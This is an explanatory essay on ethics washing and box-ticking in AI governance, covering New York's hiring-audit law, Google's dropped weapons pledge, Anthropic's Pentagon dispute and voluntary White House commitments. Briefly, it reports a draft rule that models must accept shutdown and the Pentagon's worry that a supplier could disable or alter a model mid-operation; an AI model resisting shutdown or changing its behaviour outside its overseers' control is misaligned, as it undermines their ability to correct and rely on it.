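The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government uses it for control. The psychologist Donald Campbell similarly argued that the more people rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to distort it.

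Even a carefully written requirement can turn into box-ticking. The benefits office must restore a claimant's money within two days of receiving her proof, but a caseworker with a backlog could return a slightly blurred payslip as "incomplete" and count the two days only from when a better copy arrives. The monthly chart would then show every payment arriving within two days, although some claimants had waited nine.

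The office could add a second measure that staff can't improve in the same way, such as the number of days from suspension to repayment, however many letters passed in between. Since staff may eventually find a way around that too, someone should also phone a few claimants each month and ask how long they waited.

### Floridi's five ways of evading ethics

These four mechanisms can affect organisations whose staff mean well. In 2019 Luciano Floridi, who co-wrote the framework of five AI principles, described five practices that serve an organisation's interests more directly:

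- Ethics shopping is choosing principles that justify what the organisation already does. A bank whose credit model nobody can explain might adopt a guideline that praises accuracy and barely mentions explanation.
- Ethics bluewashing is making misleading claims or taking superficial measures in order to look more ethical than one is. A company might advertise an ethics board that has never seen its main product.
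- Ethics lobbying is using voluntary ethics to delay, weaken or replace a law. An industry might tell legislators that its new code makes regulation unnecessary.
- Ethics dumping is doing abroad what would be unacceptable at home, then bringing back the results. A firm might test face recognition on people in a country with weak privacy law and sell the finished system in Europe.
- Ethics shirking is doing less ethical work wherever it seems to bring less in return. A platform might moderate English posts carefully and neglect languages spoken in poorer markets.

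Ethics washing, in the usual sense, covers both bluewashing and lobbying, which need different remedies. An outsider can expose bluewashing by comparing a claim with the facts, but this check can miss lobbying, because an industry can lobby with a code that it actually follows. Floridi's answer to lobbying was good legislation and effective enforcement. He wanted shared public standards to prevent shopping, in which organisations each assemble their own, and clearer responsibility to prevent shirking.

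Of the five, shopping is probably the easiest to mistake for good practice, because any organisation has to choose and adapt principles. One test is whether the principles have required the organisation to change anything. If a bank adopts six principles and finds that it already satisfies all of them, its practices may have been good from the start, but it more likely chose the principles to fit them.

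### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City offers the best evidence so far on whether legislation, which Floridi calls for, can prevent box-ticking. In July 2023 it became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, under Local Law 144. The law applies to employers that use software to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. They must have an independent auditor test the software every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the software.

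The auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing the share of a group that the tool selects by the share it selects from the most-selected group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, and according to the City of New York document, employers don't have to act when an audit finds bias. The auditor also has to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

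In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University looked for these audits as a job seeker might. They spent up to half an hour searching each employer's website and its profiles on job sites. Researchers then checked the students' evidence and wrote to the employers. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports the results.

| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
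| Without jobs open there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell students, so we can conclude little from it about shops or warehouses. The students also didn't apply for any jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants.

### Why a missing audit proved nothing

The researchers explicitly refused to conclude that 95% of the employers broke the law. An employer with no posted audit might not use such software, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have put the report where nobody could find it. It might also have decided that the law didn't apply, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore buy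 identical software, and only the one that admitted giving its scores the most weight would need an audit.

Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and outsiders had no way to check. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that the public cannot tell whether an employer is obeying the law. The case fits Edelman's account, since a vague rule had left employers and their lawyers to work out its meaning in private.

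The published audits looked good, with only nine of their 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many hiring tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the researchers couldn't establish why.

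Although the law was meant to expose bias, employers had a financial reason to hide bad results. A published ratio of 0.7 could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency bring a discrimination case, and that case might cost the employer far more than the city's fine of up to $1,500 a day.

An employer could also improve its ratio without improving anyone's chances. Suppose a tool recommends 30 of every 100 men and 21 of every 100 women, a ratio of 0.7. The employer lowers the pass mark, and the tool now recommends 60 men and 51 women, a ratio of 0.85. If recruiters still interview only the highest scorers, the same 30 men and 21 women get interviews. The researchers couldn't tell whether any employer had manipulated its figures.

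The rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and the reports omitted a fifth of all impact ratios for this reason. Most of the omitted ratios were for indigenous people. The rule has a sound statistical purpose, since a ratio based on five people means very little, but it leaves people in small groups without the protection of the audit.

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* reports nineteen published audits in the law's first six months, so even a job seeker who knew about the law would seldom have found one. The law did have some effect. One employer told the Cornell researchers that it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York, and the researchers thought the law might at least have forced others to examine what their software did. They could not say whether dropping the tools reduced discrimination, because nobody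 publishes impact ratios for the human recruiters who make the decisions instead.

### What the comptroller found

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of the department's work up to the previous June and called the enforcement "ineffective". The department had found one problem in 32 companies' published bias audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits, including doubts about the auditors' independence and their data.

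The department had a formal workbook for such reviews and could ask the city's technology office for expert help, but it reviewed the audits without either. The regulator's own practice was thus decoupled from its written procedure.

The department mostly waited for complaints, and received only two about these tools in two years, according to Hoodline (2026). The comptroller's staff tested the process by phoning the city's hotline with complaints of their own. Three quarters of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm advises employers on bias audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer she was accusing.

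The 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. The department was therefore checking only companies that had already posted something online. The Cornell researchers believed that the department had no power to investigate without a complaint, but the comptroller concluded that it had that power and rarely used it.

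The department replied that it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That was probably true, but it would have had no such evidence even if most employers were breaking the law, since hardly anyone could complain and nobody was looking for violations. The department fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another, but it refused to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding unreported breaches.

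Enforcement may now become stricter. A new commissioner, Sam Levine, took over in 2026 with more money, more staff and a research division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. More inspectors would help, but they would still have to apply a definition that lets employers argue that the law doesn't cover them.

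Local Law 144 is much more precise than most ethics guidelines, with a formula, a deadline and a fine. But it fines employers for failing to audit or disclose, and no audit result, however bad, requires a change to the tool. The benefits office's two-day limit, by contrast, could switch off automatic suspensions. The Cornell researchers suggest setting a minimum ratio, collecting every report in one public place and covering any software that scores applicants, whatever employers say about how they use it. The last change would probably help most, because an inspector who knew that an employer used such software could then treat a missing audit as a breach.

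### Signs and tests

The comptroller found the broken hotline by phoning it. An auditor who read only the department's procedures could easily have missed the fault. Other signs of box-ticking are just as simple to test for, but most also have an innocent explanation that a fair investigator should rule out.

| Sign | Test | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| No review has stopped or changed a project | List the last 40 reviews and what each one changed | Teams fix faults before the review; earlier drafts should show this |
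| Different projects give the same answers | Swap the projects' names and see whether the answers are still true | The projects share software or data |
| The assessment came after the decision | Compare its date with the contract, the budget and the public announcement | It updates an earlier assessment |
| Nobody can explain a requirement | Ask an outsider to trace it, from the file alone, to the harm it prevents | Part of the file is secret, and an independent person has checked it |
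| Few systems count as covered | Ask for a list of those left out, with reasons | The others really are trivial |
| Almost nobody complains | Make a test complaint and follow it | Few people have suffered harm |
| Published results are nearly all good | Ask how many assessments the organisation didn't publish | It abandoned its worst systems, and can name them |

The first sign is the most informative, but only after enough reviews. Suppose one project in ten has a fault serious enough that a competent reviewer would demand a change. The chance that ten projects in a row need no change is about 35%, so ten clean reviews are only weak evidence of box-ticking. The chance for 40 projects is about 1.5%. An office with 40 clean reviews should suspect its reviewers, unless it has good reason to think serious faults are much rarer than one in ten.

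A manager who doesn't want to wait for 40 reviews can plant a fault. She could take an old assessment, change the rate of wrongful flags from 4% to 14% and submit it under a new name. If the reviewers approve it, they aren't reading the numbers. She should tell them beforehand that she will sometimes do this, because it is fairer and they will read more carefully if any file might be the false one.

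It takes judgement to tell whether a copied answer is a sign of box-ticking. The 18 employers' audits in the Cornell study included only 13 different reports, because some employers had posted the same one as their software vendor. The city allows employers to pool their data, but each must still publish its own report. At the benefits office, two projects could reasonably give the same description of the building's computer security, but they couldn't both say that "claimants will experience minimal disruption" if one tool sends reminders and the other stops payments.

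The outsider's test works best on a single requirement. Someone who has never worked at the office should be able to trace the limit of "two working days" to its recorded reason and see whom the limit protects. Porter and colleagues value assurance cases partly because people without specialist knowledge can follow them. If the outsider finds only "required by policy 7.3", and policy 7.3 refers back to the form, the office has lost the reason.

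An organisation could also learn to pass these tests. Once managers start counting the projects that reviews have changed, reviewers may ask every team for a trivial correction, such as fixing a spelling mistake, and record it as a change. An investigator should therefore ask what each change did for people the system affects. She should also choose the projects herself, because the organisation would offer its best examples.

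### Whether AI principles are useless

Some critics think that better tests would not solve the main problem. In "The uselessness of AI ethics" (2023), the media scholar Luke Munn argues that AI principles are meaningless, because terms such as fairness are too contested or incoherent to apply; isolated, because the people meant to apply them learn and work in places that largely ignore ethics; and toothless, because breaking them has no consequences and they tend to suit corporate agendas. Munn also considers them a dangerous distraction, because they use up money and attention that could go to something more effective.

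Each charge has support. Papademas and colleagues recount that a member of the expert group that wrote the EU's 2019 guidelines called them "lukewarm" and "deliberately vague". They also found that educational resources were the least common type of tool in the OECD's catalogue, which fits Munn's complaint about isolation. Nearly all the guidelines that Corrêa and colleagues counted had no legal force.

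But Munn's first charge is weaker than it seems, because people can make a vague principle specific, as the bank did when it turned transparency into a requirement to send a letter within ten days. The philosopher Björn Lundgren replied to Munn in the same journal that guidelines have real problems but that calling them useless is an exaggeration. The charge of isolation is more a criticism of the industry than of the principles, since it would apply equally to any standard that developers had never learned to use.

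The charge of toothlessness is the most serious, and it is often correct for a purely voluntary guideline. Munn would rather people looked more broadly at systems of oppression and more narrowly at accuracy and auditing. Yet New York required audits by law, backed them with fines and still learned very little about bias in hiring. Auditing can become as empty as a list of principles when the organisation decides for itself whether the law covers it and the results have no consequences. The claim about distraction is harder to assess, because nobody has measured how many companies would have spent the money on better testing and how many would have kept it.

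In 2020, the legal scholar Elettra Bietti warned against what she called "ethics bashing". She accepted that technology companies use ethics as a façade and to resist regulation, but she objected to critics who treat ethics as nothing more than company boards and codes, or who assume that moral philosophy competes with political action. Bietti sees ethics as a way of inquiring into what people should do, including whether a company should regulate itself at all. Anyone who accuses a company of ethics washing needs some view about how it ought to behave, so the critics depend on moral reasoning themselves.

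Bietti's argument defends moral philosophy well, but guidelines less well. Munn could accept nearly all of it and still say that a page of principles on a company's website changes nothing. The argument works better against people who would replace ethics with compliance. A company can obey Local Law 144 perfectly, publish an impact ratio of 0.7 for women, and go on using the tool. If the company has also promised in its guideline to treat applicants fairly, a woman it rejected can at least ask how it reconciles that promise with the ratio.

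## What happens to published commitments when keeping them is costly

A company can usually rewrite its own guideline at any time, and it has the most reason to do so when keeping a promise starts to cost money. Once the promise is gone, a rejected applicant can no longer ask the company to explain it. People who rely on a commitment therefore need some way to judge beforehand whether the company will keep it.

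### Four conditions

Suppose the benefits office publishes the promise "We will never stop a payment until a caseworker has checked the file". The promise forbids a specific act, so people can agree on what would break it. Outsiders can check whether the office keeps it, because the office gives a claimants' charity a log of when caseworkers opened each file and when payments stopped. The promise is hard to change, since the office has agreed to give six months' notice and answer objections at a public meeting. The office has also kept the promise when doing so was costly. When 900 files piled up one January, it kept paying everyone until the caseworkers had caught up.

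A commitment such as "we value transparency" doesn't forbid any particular act, so the other conditions can't be applied to it. The best evidence for a commitment is that it has held under pressure. New commitments, such as Microsoft's draft rule that its models must accept being shut down, don't have that record yet. The pressure also has to be real. A firm that sells accounting software, for example, gives up nothing by promising not to build missiles.

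These conditions measure how firm a commitment is, not whether it is good. For example, a company might promise its customers never to help a regulator and keep that promise at great expense, leaving the public worse off.

### Google's list of forbidden uses

Google published its AI principles in 2018, apparently in response to a staff revolt over Project Maven, an American defence project, according to Bicheno (2025) in *If you don’t like Google’s AI principles… well, it has others*. It also let its contract for the project lapse. A passage in the principles headed "AI applications we will not pursue" covered weapons and other technologies "likely to cause overall harm", Love, Solon and Alba (2025) report in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*. The passage also ruled out technologies that gather or use information "for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms".

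On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list. The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025) quotes the section that replaced it, on "responsible development and deployment", in which Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" in line with users' goals, social responsibility and "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

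Building a missile guidance system would have broken Google's old promise. Under the new one, Google could build it if lawyers had reviewed the project and an officer approved each launch, because almost any project can have oversight that somebody considers appropriate. The reference to human rights still limits Google somewhat, since it would be hard to reconcile with software for tracking a persecuted minority.

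Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, gave the reasons in a blog post. They wrote that the technology had "evolved rapidly" since 2018. They also described a global competition for leadership in AI (Fortune, 2025) and argued that democracies should lead, guided by values such as freedom and equality. In *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), the American privacy group EPIC accuses Google of breaking its promise.

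Google's old list named forbidden acts fairly clearly, but outsiders could hardly have checked whether secret military work complied with it. Staff had revolted over one contract and made it hard for Google to keep, but they had no formal say over later changes. Removing the list hurt Google mainly through bad publicity.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A year later Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to choose between keeping two of its limits on Claude's use and keeping its business with the American government. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked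 for a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or possibly use another law to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing any business with it.

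Anthropic said it limited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare because it did not think Claude could carry it out reliably, and for surveillance because AI made new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". It said it was not second-guessing military operations and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military decisions. His under secretary, Emil Michael, added in a memo that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

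The complaint about a veto has some merit. Voters can remove a government but not a company's executives, and soldiers who depend on software need to know that it will work. But a supplier that declines to sell its product for one purpose doesn't control an army that can buy elsewhere. Both sides in the California case accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, so their dispute was about the punishment.

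The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a separate court.

| Date in 2026 | Federal court in California (older, narrower law) | Federal appeals court in Washington (2018 law) |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Blocks the designation temporarily | |
| 8 April | | Refuses to suspend the designation |
| 27 August | Rules mostly for Anthropic | |
| 25 September | | Upholds the designation by 2–1 |
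| 13 October | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for criticising it in public. She also ruled that Anthropic did not fit the older law's definition of an "adversary" who might sabotage a system. The government had produced no evidence that the company could reach, alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon had it. She also pointed to an email Michael sent the day after the designation, which said the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

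The 2018 law is broader. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority in Washington read it to cover the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. The judges reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions for ever. They also held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on regulating AI. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" meant deliberate subversion and deception, and warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same threat.

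Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided the petition by 20 November. Morse predicted that day that the full court would probably take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Judge Lin ruled against the first designation and the wider bans, but the second designation still stands, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

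Anthropic's limits prohibit specific acts, and the company kept them after hearing the threat. In evidence that the government did not rebut, Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from military contractors and similar clients by 50–100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The refusal may also have benefited the company. Michael accused it of using the negotiations for publicity, and the government argued that the company's valuation had since risen. Michael also said that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions if the Pentagon phoned for permission, which would make the limits less absolute than they sound.

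The limits' greatest weakness is that compliance was hard to check. Judge Lin called them "purely contractual", so Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. It also could not directly see what the Pentagon did with Claude, so an official could have broken the limits without the company finding out. The surveillance limit also covers only Americans.

Even Americans may gain little if another company takes over the work. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater" in an internal memo, but he runs a competitor, so his opinion isn't good evidence about them.

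### What sixteen companies promised the White House

Those two cases each involve one company. In July and September 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders try to make its models misbehave. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

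The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%) and Google (76.7%), while Apple scored 13.3%. All 16 reported what their models can do, which also helps promote the models. Only Google and the start-up Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams, who may have to delay or block a launch.

The scores measure what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. A company that protects its models well but doesn't disclose this gets a zero, although only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting. Companies could also get full marks without doing anything. Fourteen got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half of the 16 companies made no models that produce either. Meta's work with child-safety groups earned it the point for protecting children, even though the encryption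 on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

One of the main results is also uncertain. The average score for securing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) is given as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, though both are poor. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which scores zero in the text and 100% in the tables.

The study can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. The first seven companies to sign scored an average of 69.0% and the next eight 44.6%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already fitted the early signers' business. If so, the companies with the best scores may have promised mostly what they were going to do anyway.

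As a set, the commitments fail most of the four conditions. Few of them forbid anything, several are as vague as "protecting children", and breaking them carries no penalty. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be specific, suit each company's role and come with regular public reports. These changes would make commitments easier to check, but companies could still drop them with little consequence.

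### What OpenAI writes about

A company can also move away from ethics by talking about other things while leaving its promises in place. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, looked for this shift in OpenAI's public writing from December 2015 to July 2025. They counted words in 424 articles on the company's website and read those that mentioned ethics. They also studied 30 research publications that mentioned ethics.

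Only 16 of the 424 articles (3.8%) contained "ethics" or a related word. The article that used such words most announced a new compliance officer, and it used them only because his previous job title included "ethics". In 2024 the website articles mentioned ethics seven times, risk 386 times and safety 687 times. Of 52 research articles that OpenAI had tagged "Ethics & Safety", seven used the word "ethics" in the text. The word was more common in research publications, appearing in 31 of the 180 that the researchers checked.

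Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI increasingly leaves out the vocabulary of ethics, which they call significant ethics washing, but their counts support a weaker claim. The website articles never mention ethics from 2015 to 2018, and the seven mentions in 2024 are the most in any year, so the word was rare from the start and did not disappear over time. The yearly totals also aren't adjusted for how much OpenAI published, so an increase in publishing could explain part of the rise in mentions of "safety". Without a second company for comparison, we can't tell whether OpenAI is unusual.

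Word counts can also mislead about meaning. "Policy" appeared 143 times in 2017, mostly as a technical term for the rule a trained system uses to choose its actions. A company that writes "safety" may be making a more testable promise than one that writes "ethics", and OpenAI's Model Spec now directly names values such as honesty and care. But the choice of words can affect whose complaints get attention. A benefits tool that works exactly as its designers intended, but whose errors all affect claimants with irregular earnings, might pass a review that covered only safety.

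### Whether changing a principle is hypocrisy

Anyone who uses reflective equilibrium has to be ready to revise principles when new cases come up, and a company that never revised principles it wrote in 2018 would be ignoring a great deal of new technology. Critics who call Google's revision a broken promise assume instead that a principle should stay fixed. But honest and dishonest companies will both say that the world has changed, so telling them apart requires other evidence.

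The most useful evidence of whether a revision is honest is the reason the company recorded for the rule before it wanted to change it. Anthropic's reasons imply when each of its limits should end. If tests showed that Claude was reliable enough, the objection to lethal autonomous warfare would lose much of its force, and a new surveillance law written with AI in mind could answer the objection to surveillance. An honest revision would come with the tests or the law. If Anthropic dropped both limits without either, people could fairly conclude that it did so to win back its contracts.

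A company's reason for dropping a commitment should also apply to the specific clause it removes. Google's argument about competition could support building weapons for democracies, and a utilitarian would take seriously the risk that refusing might let worse governments take the lead. It is much harder to see how the argument supports dropping a ban on surveillance that violates international norms, because respect for those norms is part of what should distinguish democracies from their rivals.

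A company's record of revisions is also informative, because a company that honestly revises its rules as it learns should sometimes adopt a stricter one that costs it money. If new evidence were as likely to tighten a rule as to loosen it, five loosenings in a row would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. Few companies publish enough old versions for anyone to count the changes, and keeping them all online would be an easy improvement.

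Internal records could settle many cases by showing whether a company discussed the new rule before or after a customer asked for it. Judge Lin used similar evidence about the Pentagon, reasoning that officials who really thought Anthropic was a saboteur would not have told the company the next day that a deal was close.

The public evidence suggests that Google more likely revised its principles because its incentives changed than because it learned something. Its stated reasons don't explain why it removed the surveillance clause, and Bicheno notes that the blog post did not highlight what had been removed. Internal records might show otherwise.

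Still, a company is hypocritical when it leaves a promise on its website and ignores it, not when it openly changes a rule and then follows the new one. If critics attack every revision equally, companies will learn to leave their promises unrevised and ignore them.

### Whether law, contracts or company structure bind better

A contract is harder to change than a promise because the other party has to agree. But the people at risk usually aren't parties to it. Anthropic and the Pentagon could have agreed to remove the surveillance limit without giving any American under surveillance a say. A seller that can't see how customers use its product will also seldom know when to enforce the contract.

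Better drafting can fix some of this. The benefits office could require its supplier to pay £500 to any claimant whose payment stops before a caseworker has checked the file, and to give an outside auditor access to the logs. English law lets a contract give people outside it the right to enforce its terms, so this one could let claimants sue the supplier for the £500.

A supplier could instead build the limit into the software. This would bind customers more tightly but also make the Pentagon's complaint more reasonable, because the company could then actually stop a model from working. The majority in Washington already treated training a model with such limits as a security risk, even if the motive was good.

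A company's structure affects who makes decisions, and so how much pressure its commitments face. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. Normally only shareholders can sue if the directors neglect that purpose, so this protects outsiders indirectly at best. OpenAI went further and put a non-profit board in charge. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was back within a week. Whether or not the board was right to dismiss him, its formal power was not enough to make the decision last. Wilfley and colleagues take this as a sign that governance can't be relied on if it gives way to pressure.

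Unlike the other arrangements, law also binds a company's competitors. A company that keeps an expensive promise may lose the work to one that never made it. A law removes the reward for not promising, and it can attach a penalty that the company doesn't set for itself. New York's hiring audits show that a law with a vague definition and few inspectors can still achieve little. Wang and colleagues note that there is hardly any evidence yet comparing compulsory rules for AI with voluntary ones.

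The government may also be the customer. When the judges in Washington refused to suspend the designation in April, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Courts that defer this much will rarely protect a supplier that keeps its commitments. On the majority's view, the Constitution gave Anthropic little protection when it insisted on limits on AI in a contract, although it had a protected right to argue for them.

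A law could protect people more directly than the supplier's terms did. If Congress clearly banned the use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans, a clause allowing "all lawful uses" would no longer permit it, whichever company supplied the model.
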